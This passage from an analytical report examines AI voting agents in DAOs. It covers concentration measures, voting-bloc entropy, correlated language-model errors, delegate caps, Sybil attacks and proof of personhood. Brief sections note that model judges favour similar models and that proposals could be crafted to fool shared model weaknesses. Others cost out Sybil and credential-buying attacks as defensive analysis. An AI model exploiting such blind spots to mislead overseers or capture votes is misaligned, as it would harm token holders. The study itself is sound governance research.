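A high score shows that the model can predict what a DAO will do, but not that the DAO was right. Large holders decide many of these votes, and other voters tend to follow the author of the proposal, so a model could match the results by learning to do the same. A delegate that always matched the result would be useless as a check, because its vote would never change the outcome. Any contribution from the model would come from the roughly 255 proposals where it disagreed with the result, and the study doesn't examine whether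 it was right about those.

The researchers compared the model's choices with later market movements. The token's price rose after 46 to 52 per cent of the decisions that the model supported, depending on the type of proposal, except in a small group of multiple-choice votes, where the figure was 32 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's choices made economic sense, but it is weak evidence because a coin toss would do about as well. The figures were similar for the decisions that voters adopted, but the model had agreed with voters more than nine times out of ten, so the two groups contained mostly the same proposals.

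On the contested proposals, DAO-AI voted with 66.8 per cent of voters on average, but those voters held only 45.3 per cent of the voting power, so its votes were closer to those of most voters than to those of the large holders. Some members would welcome that, but it would be wrong for a delegate meant to represent a particular large holder. DAO-AI also had no information about any individual's views, so it would have cast the same vote for two holders who disagreed.

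### Predicting one person's vote

Personal agents need a different test. Event Horizon asked whether people would prefer ten humans voting by hand or 10,000 agents that matched their owners' preferences with a hypothetical 90 per cent accuracy. Event Horizon's update gave the number of agents but no measurement of how well they matched their owners.

Even a measured accuracy of 90 per cent could mean very little. If a holder approves 90 of every 100 proposals, a program that always votes yes is 90 per cent accurate but gets all ten objections wrong. If the agent is there to stop bad payments, those ten votes are the ones it most needs to get right.

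The kind of error also affects the result. Suppose 10,000 holders with equal votes have agents that are 90 per cent accurate, and 5,300 of the holders oppose a proposal.

| How the agents make mistakes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 4,700 | 5,300 | Fails |
| 10% of each side's agents vote the wrong way | 4,760 | 5,240 | Fails |
| The same number of mistakes, all by opponents' agents | 5,700 | 4,300 | Passes |

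Agents' voting mistakes mostly cancel out when they are spread evenly across both sides. But if all the agents lean towards approval, the same number of mistakes can reverse the result, and adding more agents does not help.

To test such an agent fairly, researchers would hide some of a holder's past votes, have the agent predict them, and report its score separately for approvals and objections. They would compare the agent with a program that always approves and with one that copies a well-known delegate. They would also ask holders to vote again on some proposals a few weeks later, because an agent can't reasonably be expected to match a holder's earlier votes more closely than the holder does.

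Some errors happen before the agent votes. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes discussions in which each person had an AI agent represent their views. The agent chose which questions to ask, what to remember, and how to interpret a vague answer. For example, someone who says they want the treasury spent "responsibly" might mean spending less or investing more. A wrong guess by the agent would affect every later vote on spending.

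The agents in that project also proposed statements for the whole group and ranked them, and the highest-ranked statement won. The foundation compares this to a popularity contest and warns that agreement stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. A holder who wants an agent to defend an unpopular view should therefore check how the agent votes when it predicts that view will lose.

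## Concentration of voting power

The ten largest holders in the example organisation own 39 per cent of the tokens. When all ten vote and only 5 per cent of the small holders do, they cast 93 per cent of the votes. Automatic voting could reduce this imbalance by adding the votes of small holders who would otherwise not vote. But if many of them use the same software, their votes are correlated, and the usual measures of concentration don't show how much influence the software's provider has gained.

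### Three common measures

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest holders. Another is the smallest number of voters who together have a majority. A third, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the voters' squared shares. It equals 1 if one person has every vote and 0.1 if ten people have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of voters with equal shares who would produce the same index.

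The results depend heavily on whether the calculation covers all tokens or only the votes people cast.

| Measure, example organisation | All tokens | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten largest holders | 39% | 93% |
| Smallest group with a majority | 1,111 | 5 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.023 | 0.127 |

By the index, the organisation looks like a group of 44 equal holders, but its votes look like those of eight.

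The combined share of the ten largest holders doesn't show whether one of them owns most of it. The size of the smallest group with a majority shows how few people could decide a vote, but not whether those people ever agree. The Herfindahl index can be the same whether one voter has control or several must agree. It is about 0.25 if one voter has just over half the votes, and so decides everything, while thousands of others share the rest. It is also 0.25 if four voters have a quarter each, although three of them are then needed for a majority.

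### Turnout and concentration in DAOs

*Systematizing DAO Governance* has some of the newest figures, from 5 October 2026. It began with 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a voting website, and kept 54 after removing tests, duplicates and organisations whose tokens it couldn't match to market data. In the median organisation, average turnout on recent proposals was 4.3 per cent of all tokens. The largest delegate held a median of 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the top two together usually held at least half.

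The study also counted how many delegates it would take to meet the quorum. In 24 of the 38 organisations where this could be calculated, the largest delegate could meet it alone. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until more holders delegated. Only 25 of the 54 organisations had finished a vote in the previous year. The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 14 of 23 recently active ones, which suggests that the concentration is not mostly in abandoned projects.

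Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, including Botto, in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Han and colleagues also measured concentration in the study of 179 DAOs mentioned earlier.

| Study | DAOs measured | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematizing DAO Governance* | 52 | Data from October 2026 | Ten largest delegates have a median of 98% of delegated votes |
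| Pahari and colleagues | 48 | Data from September 2025 | Ten largest holders have over half the voting power in 39 DAOs |
| Earlier study by Han and colleagues | 179 | Published in 2023 | Three largest holders have 67% on average |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some studies count delegated votes and others count tokens. But the studies all show that a few accounts usually hold most of the power. It is less clear whether this concentration is falling. Han and colleagues cite evidence that ownership has spread out over time in the average DAO, but *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which holders with above-average stakes kept buying more.

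Turnout is low partly because many tokens can't vote. Pahari and colleagues found that 36 of the 48 DAOs they studied required holders to register, in some cases by locking up their tokens. On average, 21 per cent of the tokens in circulation were registered. At Botto, the figure was about 40 per cent. Many of the unregistered tokens were on exchanges or in lending services. An exchange could in principle vote with its customers' tokens, and Binance registered to do so at Uniswap in 2022. It withdrew after a public outcry, saying the registration had been a mistake.

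### Who could decide at Compound and Uniswap

*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) found that it took an average of 2.84 voters to reach half the votes on a proposal at Compound. Falk and colleagues extended the count to four DAOs (Compound, Uniswap, Aave and Lido), using votes up to December 2022. On most proposals, the three or four largest voters cast at least half of the votes. The number of voters made little difference to this concentration, though Uniswap averaged 773 per proposal and Lido fewer than seven.

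*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that the two largest voters at Uniswap cast 65 per cent of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022. Its sample included preliminary polls as well as formal votes, which may explain why the concentration looks even greater. Concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl index, fell slowly over the period.

Large holders don't always win. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed Uniswap's plan to expand to BNB Chain, a rival blockchain, and lost the vote. Some of the delegates who outvoted the firm were using votes it had assigned to them. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that project insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide alone in only 7.54 per cent of them. Voting power in the other DAOs could still be highly concentrated, because the insiders might need just one or two allies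 to win.

There is also no clear evidence that investors mind concentrated voting power. *Systematizing DAO Governance* found that DAOs with more token holders tended to have a higher market value, but it detected no link between value and concentration. It compared only 28 DAOs, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Tokens, shares and reputation

Company shares, like DAO tokens, give votes in proportion to ownership, but shareholder turnout is much higher. Han and colleagues put it at around 80 per cent for institutional investors and 30 per cent for individuals. Companies can also bar some shares from voting, such as those the company itself holds or has promised to staff who haven't earned them yet. A DAO's tokens are interchangeable, so it has to block particular accounts instead. Pahari and colleagues found one DAO that had allowed treasury tokens to be registered for voting and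 five that had allowed tokens to be registered before their recipients had earned them.

Some organisations weight votes by reputation. Han and colleagues give the example of MolochDAO, which uses this method for funding decisions. If members can't sell their reputation, nobody can quickly buy a majority. But someone has to decide which work earns reputation, and the founders may stay in control for years if newcomers earn it slowly. An AI agent might also build reputation faster than any person if the organisation awards it based on the number of contributions.

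None of these systems prevents people from voting together. If 2,000 members with equal reputations all used the same voting software, they would form as large a bloc as 2,000 holders with equal tokens.

### Voting-bloc entropy

Measures based on accounts can't detect such a bloc. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, propose grouping voters with similar interests and measuring how the tokens are spread across the groups. In principle, two voters belong to the same bloc if they gain or lose from the same outcomes. The version that the researchers use in their proofs depends only on the largest bloc:

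voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(tokens in the largest bloc / all tokens)

The result is 0 if one bloc has every token, 1 if the largest bloc has half, and 2 if the largest bloc has a quarter. A higher number means power is more dispersed.

Fábrega and colleagues use this entropy measure to prove how several practices affect concentration. If a holder spreads tokens over many accounts, the entropy stays the same because the accounts still form one bloc. Combining several decisions into a single ballot tends to lower the entropy, since people who would disagree on the separate questions may cast the same vote. Pressure to follow influential members also lowers it, which is an argument for secret ballots.

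The paper also counts people who don't care enough to vote as a bloc, which it calls the "inactivity whale". Delegation can therefore make voting power less concentrated. It raises the entropy if it moves tokens out of this bloc and no delegate ends up with more than the bloc had.

Nobody can observe directly what each voter stands to gain, so the researchers estimated the blocs from voting records. They took ten proposals at a time and used k-means clustering to group voters with similar records into three blocs. They tested the method on Uniswap, where a preliminary poll helps people reach agreement before the final vote. As expected if the method worked, it found larger blocs in the final votes, where average entropy was 0.66, compared with 0.78 in the polls.

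They then applied it to 34 DAOs, including these:

| DAO | Average entropy | Approximate share of largest bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.99 | 50% |
| Arbitrum | 0.93 | 53% |
| Uniswap | 0.74 | 60% |
| Aave | 0.54 | 69% |

The last column reverses the formula to make the scores easier to read. Fábrega and colleagues warn that scores can't be directly compared between DAOs, so the measure is more useful for tracking one organisation over time. The method also sorts everyone into three groups, so it can't detect more than three blocs. People may vote alike because they independently reached the same conclusion, for example that the organisation should repair a security flaw. The researchers suggest giving less weight to such uncontroversial proposals.

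### How automatic voting changes the figures

Suppose 2,000 small holders in the example organisation adopt one provider's voting rule, and 5 per cent of the other small holders cast their own votes. The ten large holders vote as before. The provider's software casts 200,000 votes, and total turnout rises from 420,500 votes to 610,500.

| Measure | Before | After, counting accounts separately | After, counting the provider as one bloc |
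|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 42% | 61% | 61% |
| Largest share of votes cast | 29% | 20% | 33% |
| Smallest group with a majority | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.127 | 0.060 | 0.168 |

If the 2,000 accounts follow one source, that source and the largest holder can together decide every vote, even though automatic voting has made the organisation more democratic by the usual measures. Turnout is up by almost half, the concentration index has fallen by more than half, and a majority now requires eight accounts.

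The provider can't yet win alone, because the ten large holders have 390,000 votes and could together outvote it. But if just over 4,000 small holders used the software, the provider would have more votes than everyone else combined.

Voting-bloc entropy gives a different result. If all the other voters act independently, it rises from 0.79 to 1.36, because the largest bloc in both cases is non-voters, whose share of tokens has shrunk from 58 per cent to 39. If the calculation includes only votes cast, the entropy falls from 1.81 to 1.61. The second calculation is more relevant to who can approve the agent's next payment, since non-voters can't approve anything. The first also includes non-voters, who could still turn up to oppose the payment.

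The provider's power also depends on the software. If the software follows a published rule that the provider can't change, the provider can't choose how it votes on a particular payment, and holders may have picked the rule because they agree with it. Their votes would then match for much the same reason that members of a political party vote alike. The provider has far more power if it can update the rule for everyone at once, or if a language model decides each vote.

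Voting power has already become concentrated in a similar way without AI. Curve, a trading service, gives the most votes and income to holders who lock up their tokens for four years. Many holders want the income but not the wait, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary called Convex. They get a tradable token in return and keep most of the income, while Convex gets the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex had 53 per cent of the voting power at Curve, and that another intermediary, Aura, had 65 per cent at the trading service Balancer. These holders gave up their votes for convenience, which is also the main attraction of automatic voting.

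### Why a better judge can make decisions worse

A well-informed delegate can do the same harm as the proxy advisers described earlier, and the loss of accuracy can be larger in a big group. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all delegate to someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80 per cent.

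The harm begins well before the delegate has a majority. In the next table, the better judge is one of the 101 voters, and everyone who doesn't delegate votes independently.

| Votes held by the better judge | Votes cast by others | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98% |
| 11 | 90 | 95% |
| 21 | 80 | 86% |
| 51 or more | 50 or fewer | 80% |

Delegation looks better when few people vote. A majority vote needs 17 independent voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, to match one delegate who is right 80 per cent of the time. In a DAO where three or four large holders decide most votes, a well-informed delegate could therefore be right more often.

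Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) studied a general version of this problem in *Liquid Democracy*. In their model, voters belong to a social network and can delegate to acquaintances who are more likely to be right. The researchers proved that no method of delegating can both avoid noticeable harm in all large groups and bring a real improvement in at least some networks if each voter's choice depends only on information about their own acquaintances. A voter with only that information can tell that a delegate is well informed, but not that thousands of others have chosen the same delegate.

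They also found that a central system can meet both conditions if it limits how many votes any delegate can collect, since the limit leaves enough separate judges to correct one another.

Other researchers disagree about how well the theorem applies to real delegation. *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) is more pessimistic, and describes cases where natural ways of delegating did much worse than either direct voting or giving every vote to one person. It also shows that delegating to less informed voters can improve the result, which undermines the advice to choose the best-informed delegate.

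*In Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Halpern and colleagues, 2023) is more optimistic. It assumes that people choose delegates partly at random, with some tendency to prefer those who know more. Under several versions of this assumption, large groups very probably benefit from delegation, because the average voter becomes better informed and no delegate collects too many votes.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how people choose delegates. If holders choose people they know, their votes may spread out enough for delegation to help. Voting software seems more likely to cause the problem that Kahng and colleagues identified, because people tend to choose a popular product or accept the default in their wallet app. Even if each of 2,000 holders sensibly picks the most accurate agent available, the organisation could end up relying on that one agent's judgement.

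### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using several providers would help if their agents made different mistakes. Suppose the 2,000 holders split evenly between four providers, each with 50,000 votes. If the providers act independently, a majority again needs at least five voters, and the Herfindahl index is 0.087, below its level before automation. But if all four approve the same bad payment, they have the same effect as one provider with 200,000 votes.

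Language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models tended to share mistakes even when different companies had built them.

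Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, with models' mistakes becoming more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models used as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. This would be a problem if a voting agent reviewed proposals from a governed agent running on a similar model.

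Shared mistakes can cancel most of the benefit of having many voters. Suppose 101 agents are each right 60 per cent of the time. On half of the proposals they all reach the same conclusion, and on the other half they judge independently. The majority is right 60 per cent of the time on the first half and 98 per cent on the second, or 79 per cent overall. A single delegate who is right 80 per cent of the time would do slightly better than a majority vote of all 101 agents.

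This evidence comes mainly from test questions, not votes on real proposals, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they may also share fewer. Agreement between models can also be informative. In Kota's prediction-market test, confident unanimous answers were nearly always right. But an attacker would look for the cases where the models agree on a wrong answer, and a proposal that fooled one model might fool the others, even in a system like Cybergov that gives each model different instructions.

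### Caps on delegates

The most direct response is to limit how many votes one delegate can cast. In *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*, Halaburda (2025) suggests capping voting rights and limiting each entity's voting power, citing research that found eight accounts controlled about half the votes at Compound. Xia and colleagues propose limiting the share of votes that AI agents can have, and note that no current DAO enforces such a limit. This limit would be hard to enforce if voters did not disclose which votes were automatic.

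A cap can also hurt the small holders it is meant to protect. If the example organisation limited each delegate to 5 per cent of all tokens, or 50,000 votes, and ignored any votes above that, the provider with 2,000 followers would lose three-quarters of its votes. The small holders who chose it would lose most of their influence because their delegate was popular. It would again take five voters to form a majority, but the largest holder's share of the votes cast would rise from 20 to 26 per cent, because that holder owns its tokens and the cap applies only to delegates.

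It would be fairer to stop the provider from accepting followers once it reached the cap. The other 1,500 holders could then choose a different provider or vote themselves. This is closer to the method that Kahng and colleagues found could work, but a provider could evade the cap by spreading its followers over several accounts. It could also avoid becoming a delegate by running software that votes through each holder's own account. The voting contract would then record 2,000 separate voters, and the cap would never apply.

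Holders could also split their votes between several delegates. Pahari and colleagues found that 0x Protocol, a trading service, was the only DAO in their sample that let an account do this, and the only one where delegation made voting power less concentrated. One case isn't strong evidence, but splitting votes doesn't take voting power away from any holder. A holder with 100 tokens could assign 25 to each of four agents, so that one faulty agent would misuse only a quarter of them.

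A council limits concentration more strictly. At Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, token holders elect seven council members for six months, and each member has one vote regardless of how many tokens supported them. If all seven vote, four must agree on a decision. The disadvantage is that holders can't withdraw their support from a council member before the term ends, whereas they could withdraw it from a delegate.

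### Requiring different kinds of voting agent

An organisation could also require its voting agents to differ, for example by using models from different companies. That rule would not be enough, because the most accurate models share mistakes even when they come from different companies. It would also be hard to enforce, because a voting contract can't check which model produced a vote.

Testing what the agents do would be better. The organisation could give each one a mix of old proposals with known outcomes and new ones with deliberate flaws, such as a payment whose code doesn't match its description. It could then record which flaws each agent missed. Two agents that each missed ten of 100 flaws would miss about one in common if their mistakes were independent. If they missed eight in common, the organisation could reasonably put both under a single cap. It would need to keep the test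 secret and change it often, since a provider that knew the flaws could train its agent to find them.

Voting records could supplement these tests. Fábrega and colleagues suggest that a DAO could adjust how much voting power it lends to a group of delegates to keep its entropy within a target range. The records would be less useful for routine payments, where good agents should nearly always agree. A target for disagreement could also reward bad judgement, because an agent that voted at random would look independent. The organisation should therefore first require every agent to meet a minimum standard of accuracy, then prefer those that make different mistakes.

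## Many accounts under one controller

A voting contract records 2,000 separate voters whether 2,000 holders follow one provider or one person has 2,000 accounts. Anyone can open a blockchain account in seconds without giving a name, and software can open thousands.

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by using many accounts to pose as different participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem in a study of networks that keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers. The copies protect the file only if the computers belong to different people.

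Douceur asked how such a network could check newcomers without a trusted authority. It could give each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, but everyone would have to solve it at the same time, or one computer could pass under one name after another. Even then, someone with 50 times the minimum computing power could pose as 50 participants. If existing participants vouched for newcomers instead, a large enough group of attackers could vouch for any number of fake ones. Douceur concluded that a large network can't rule out the attack without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

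Token-weighted voting gets around this by counting tokens instead of participants, since opening an account doesn't create any tokens.

### Why splitting tokens gains nothing

It is a common mistake to think that having many wallets multiplies a holder's power by itself. Under one token, one vote, spreading the same tokens over more accounts adds no votes. Votes in proportion to tokens are also the only arrangement under which holders gain nothing either by splitting their tokens or by merging them with other people's. To see why, let *f(t)* again be the number of votes that an account with *t* tokens casts:

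1. Splitting never pays if the whole has at least as many votes as its parts: *f(a + b)* ≥ *f(a)* + *f(b)*.
2. Merging never pays if the whole has at most as many votes as its parts: *f(a + b)* ≤ *f(a)* + *f(b)*.
3. Both conditions hold only if *f(a + b)* = *f(a)* + *f(b)*.
4. Two tokens must then give 2 × *f(1)* votes, three tokens 3 × *f(1)*, and *t* tokens *t* × *f(1)*.

Fractions of a token don't change the result, because every token has a smallest unit and the same steps work for those units.

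A rule can resist splitting without being proportional. If votes grew with the square of the tokens, two holders with 100 tokens each would have 10,000 votes each, or 40,000 together if they merged their accounts. Splitting would lose votes, but small holders would have a reason to hand their tokens to a larger holder. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves a similar result for the rewards Bitcoin pays to people whose computers maintain its blockchain. The proof needs extra conditions, such as paying out the whole reward, because each person's share also depends on how much computing power everyone else contributes.

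Under one token, one vote, a holder can hide concentration by using many accounts. If the largest holder in the example organisation spread its 120,000 tokens over 1,200 accounts, it would have the same votes as before. But the Herfindahl index for all tokens would fall from 0.023 to 0.008, as if the organisation had 122 equal holders instead of 44.

### The price of softening wealth's influence

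Some organisations consider giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so that wealth counts for less. An account with 10,000 tokens would then have 100 votes, only ten times as many as an account with 100 tokens. But as *Hybrid-DAOs* points out, a holder who splits 10,000 tokens evenly among 100 accounts gets ten votes from each, or 1,000 in all.

Fees make splitting tokens across accounts more expensive but don't prevent it. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) works out the best strategy for an attacker who pays a fee to fund each account and vote from it. Under square-root weighting, the attacker should leave tokens worth as much as the fee in each account. If the fee in the example organisation were $10, the price of one token, each account would hold one token and cast one vote at a total cost of $20.

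Suppose the ten large holders and 305 small ones vote, as before. Square-root weighting gives them about 4,955 votes. An outsider could outvote them all for about $99,000, half of it in tokens that the attacker could sell afterwards. Someone who put the whole $99,000 into tokens in a single account would have about 100 votes. Under one token, one vote, outvoting the same people would take more than 420,500 tokens, worth $4.2 million. (These figures ignore the quorum, which the organisation would have to reset for the smaller number of votes.)

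Bennett and colleagues prove that every rule based only on account balances has this weakness. If a certain balance gives an account some votes, someone with ten times as much money can fill ten times as many accounts to that balance, so their votes grow at least in proportion to their wealth. A minimum balance or a higher fee raises the price of each vote but doesn't change this. Under square-root weighting, quadrupling the fee only halves the number of votes a dollar buys, and honest small holders have to pay the higher fee too.

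To estimate the cost of an attack, the researchers took the ten most recent votes completed at each of five DAOs as of April 2026 and calculated how much money it would take to match all the votes people had cast.

| DAO | Average cost under one token, one vote | Average cost under square-root weighting |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
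| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

These votes did not use the rule described in the second column. The column also assumes that only the attacker splits tokens and that nobody else turns out to resist. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack could bring out more voters, but even with ten times the turnout, square-root weighting would still be far cheaper to attack. If every holder split their tokens in the best way, votes would again be roughly proportional to wealth, and everyone would have paid fees to split.

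*Voting with Time Commitment for Decentralized Governance* similarly shows that votes based on tokens alone can't resist both Sybil attacks and rule by the wealthy. It proposes bond voting, in which holders get more votes per token if they lock their tokens for longer. In *Using time to make better collective decisions*, co-author chrisbergaus gives the example of 100 tokens that carry three times the voting power if their owner locks them for three periods. Splitting those tokens among several accounts gains the owner nothing, because votes stay proportional to tokens for any given lock period. The method reduces the influence of wealth only if locking tokens is a greater sacrifice for large holders than for small ones. A founder who never planned to sell would lose little by choosing the longest period.

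### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to reflect how strongly people feel about an issue as well as how many are on each side. People often use the name for square-root weighting too, but that has a different purpose. In the original method, voters receive a budget of credits and spend them on the issues they care about. One vote on an issue costs one credit, two cost four, and ten cost 100. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, voters buy more only while the issue matters enough to them.

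Square-root weighting uses the same arithmetic, but an account's votes depend on how many tokens it holds. A wealthy holder who hardly cares about an issue gets more votes than a poorer one who cares a lot, and neither gives anything up by voting.

Quadratic voting also depends on each person having one account. Ten votes cost 100 credits from one account, but someone with ten accounts can cast one vote from each for ten credits in total. Bennett and colleagues note that Lalley and Weyl, who developed the theory behind the method, assumed each voter had a single verified identity and warned against relying on the method for high-stakes decisions without verified identities.

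### Where the number of accounts still matters

An organisation that counts tokens in its formal votes can still reward extra accounts through other rules, such as a cap on votes per account. If the example organisation limited each account to 20,000 votes, the largest holder could keep all 120,000 by using six accounts. Botto's proposed limit of 100,000 points per image had the same weakness. Someone without any tokens could also use 1,000 accounts to collect 100,000 of Botto's free weekly points, unless Botto's login checks stopped them.

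New projects often give governance tokens to early users, which is known as an airdrop. Someone who poses as 500 users can collect 500 shares. The tokens are real, so later votes count them in full, and no check at the time of voting would reveal how their owner got them.

Paying delegates can also reward them for splitting their votes across accounts. The Arbitrum scheme described earlier required 200,000 votes for a delegate to be paid, so a delegate with 400,000 could be paid twice by posing as two people, if nobody checked. Beccuti and Schneider's rule, which pays the winning side only if it includes a majority of delegates, would also need a way to confirm that the delegates are different people.

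On a forum, twenty accounts praising a proposal can look like broad support, even if one person writes every comment. Voting agents make this more serious because some read the forum before they vote. A few fake commenters who own no tokens could then influence thousands of real votes.

*Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), Event Horizon's proposal at Arbitrum for the loan of 7 million ARB, offered each pool member a free voter pass that they couldn't transfer. The whole pool voted for whatever most participating pass holders chose, so each pass, including any held by a fake account, had more power when fewer people voted. If 15 genuine members voted, someone with 16 passes could direct the entire pool, worth about $3.5 million at the price Event Horizon later used.

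The proposal included several safeguards. Members would need a Gitcoin Passport, which collects evidence that a real person uses an account. Any three members of a five-person committee could change the pool's vote to "Abstain", and the DAO could recall the loan through a Snapshot vote. Event Horizon also argued that the pool was too small to pass a proposal without wide support from other delegates.

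That last point offers little protection in a close vote, and the committee could act only if it noticed the attack in time. 7 million abstentions could still help a bad proposal pass where abstentions count towards the quorum. The later use of multiple accounts showed that Event Horizon's checks did not keep everyone out.

### Proving that each voter is a person

Proof of personhood checks that each account belongs to a different human being, without having to reveal who that person is. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) distinguishes identity, which tells one person from another by their attributes, from personhood, which gives every real person the right to take part.

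Existing systems use different kinds of evidence. Worldcoin scans people's irises, BrightID uses their social connections, and Gitcoin Passport combines several sources. Bennett and colleagues warn that these checks can expose private information, exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and fail if attackers buy other people's credentials.

Voting credentials can be cheap to buy compared with the treasury they help control. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) cites an allegation that Worldcoin credentials once sold for $30. If the example organisation gave each verified person one vote and 315 people took part, an attacker could outvote them by buying 316 credentials at that price, for a total of $9,480. Equal votes would end the large holders' dominance, but they would make the organisation far cheaper to take over when turnout is low.

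Bennett and colleagues therefore suggest combining the methods. A proposal might need both a majority of tokens and support from a minimum number of verified people. An attacker would then have to buy the tokens as well as the credentials.

### What went wrong at Idena

Ohlhaver and colleagues studied Idena, a blockchain designed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Coauthors Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman, who owned its tokens, had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

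Every one to three weeks, all Idena participants logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. In each puzzle, they chose which order of a set of pictures told a story. Testing everyone at once made it hard for one person to pass under several names, for the reason Douceur had given. To discourage account sales, Idena also locked a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after the sale, which would close the account and leave the buyer with nothing.

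These defences worked against bots and account sales between August 2019 and May 2022. However, operators began paying real people to solve the puzzles while keeping the account keys themselves. An account earned $2 to $14 per session, which was enough to pay people in Russia and Indonesia. Pictures from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part.

Twenty-three operators controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts by May 2022, and three of them controlled 19 per cent. This estimate comes from groups of accounts that acted at the same moment and sent their earnings to the same place. Two operators, with about 14 per cent of the accounts between them, confirmed that they paid participants. The evidence about the others is less direct, because payments made outside the blockchain leave no record on it.

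But the operators did not control 40 per cent of the votes, because in March 2021 Idena had started letting accounts join declared pools. These pools were cheaper to run, though each had only one vote.

| Type of account, May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 27% | 89% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 2.4% |

This protected Idena's votes because the operators cared more about saving money than about voting. An operator could have taken accounts out of a pool and regained a separate vote for each after three sessions, but the researchers saw nobody do this. In an organisation with a large treasury to win, operators would have more reason to hide their pools. The puzzles would also be a weaker barrier today, because current AI models can follow a story told in pictures.

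### Credentials that a buyer can't trust

Idena verified that its participants existed but could not detect who was directing their accounts. In *Democratic Voting in DAOs*, Ford (2026) takes this as a warning that proof of personhood does not establish whose interests a participant represents.

Ford's team has built a system meant to make bought credentials unreliable. People register in person and then go alone into a booth, where a machine prints one real credential and as many fake ones as they want. All of them appear to work, but the system counts only votes cast with the real one. The voter can tell which is real from the order of printing but can't prove it to anyone later, so someone who buys a credential can't be sure its votes will count.

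In a user study, 96 per cent of participants understood how to use the credentials, and 53 per cent said they would create a fake one in real life. These results are encouraging, but the design relies on people wanting to deceive the buyer. Many of Idena's participants may not have understood what their keys were for. Registering in person would also be difficult for a DAO whose members live around the world and prefer to stay anonymous.

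A holder who wants software to vote on their behalf would have to give it their real credential, just as someone selling their vote might give theirs to a buyer. The vote would look the same in both cases.

### Finding fake accounts by their behaviour

Organisations can also look for accounts that behave alike. DuPont (2023), in *New Online Communities*, trained a neural network on Snapshot voting records and grouped voters with similar patterns. In one run covering 300,000 votes, the method identified 9,947 potential Sybils among 69,150 voters without a known name. Merging suspected Sybils typically reduced the number of separate voters by 2 to 5 per cent.

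DuPont gives no error rate for these results and says the method still needs validation. DuPont also treats a cluster of very similar voters as a Sybil, which could misclassify genuine holders. If 2,000 of them used the same standing rule, they would vote identically and could look like one person with 2,000 accounts.

Researchers have measured error rates for airdrops, or token giveaways, by comparing their results with lists of suspected accounts. The method in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) found about 92 per cent of the Sybil accounts in its test and scored above 90 per cent on every measure. It used clues such as when an account first received money and when it first joined a giveaway. Voting records contain different clues, so the method may not be as accurate on them.

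Even an accurate detector can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones if fake accounts are rare. Suppose 100 of the 6,100 small accounts in the example organisation are fake, and a detector flags 92 per cent of fake accounts and 2 per cent of genuine ones. It would flag 92 fake accounts and 120 genuine ones.

Attackers can also hide the most obvious sign of common control, a shared source of money, by funding their accounts through an exchange. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) compares the accounts' behavior instead. Its method turns each account's history into a sequence of symbols for the timing and type of its transactions, then compresses two histories together with ordinary file-compression software. If the combined file is unusually small, the histories repeat the same patterns, perhaps because one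 script produced both.

In the best result, two randomly chosen Sybil accounts were more alike than two randomly chosen ordinary accounts about 84 per cent of the time. The method is therefore useful for finding accounts that resemble a known suspect. But this figure doesn't measure how often an accusation would be wrong, and similar accounts can belong to different people who use the same script. An organisation could reasonably ask for more evidence from the accounts it finds this way before taking away their votes.

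### Registering voting agents

An organisation could also keep a register of voting agents that lists each agent's principal, the person or organisation it votes for. Regent's permissions already link an agent to a holder's account. The register would also link that account to a person and the agent to its provider. It could list the agent's current rule or model and anyone who can change it.

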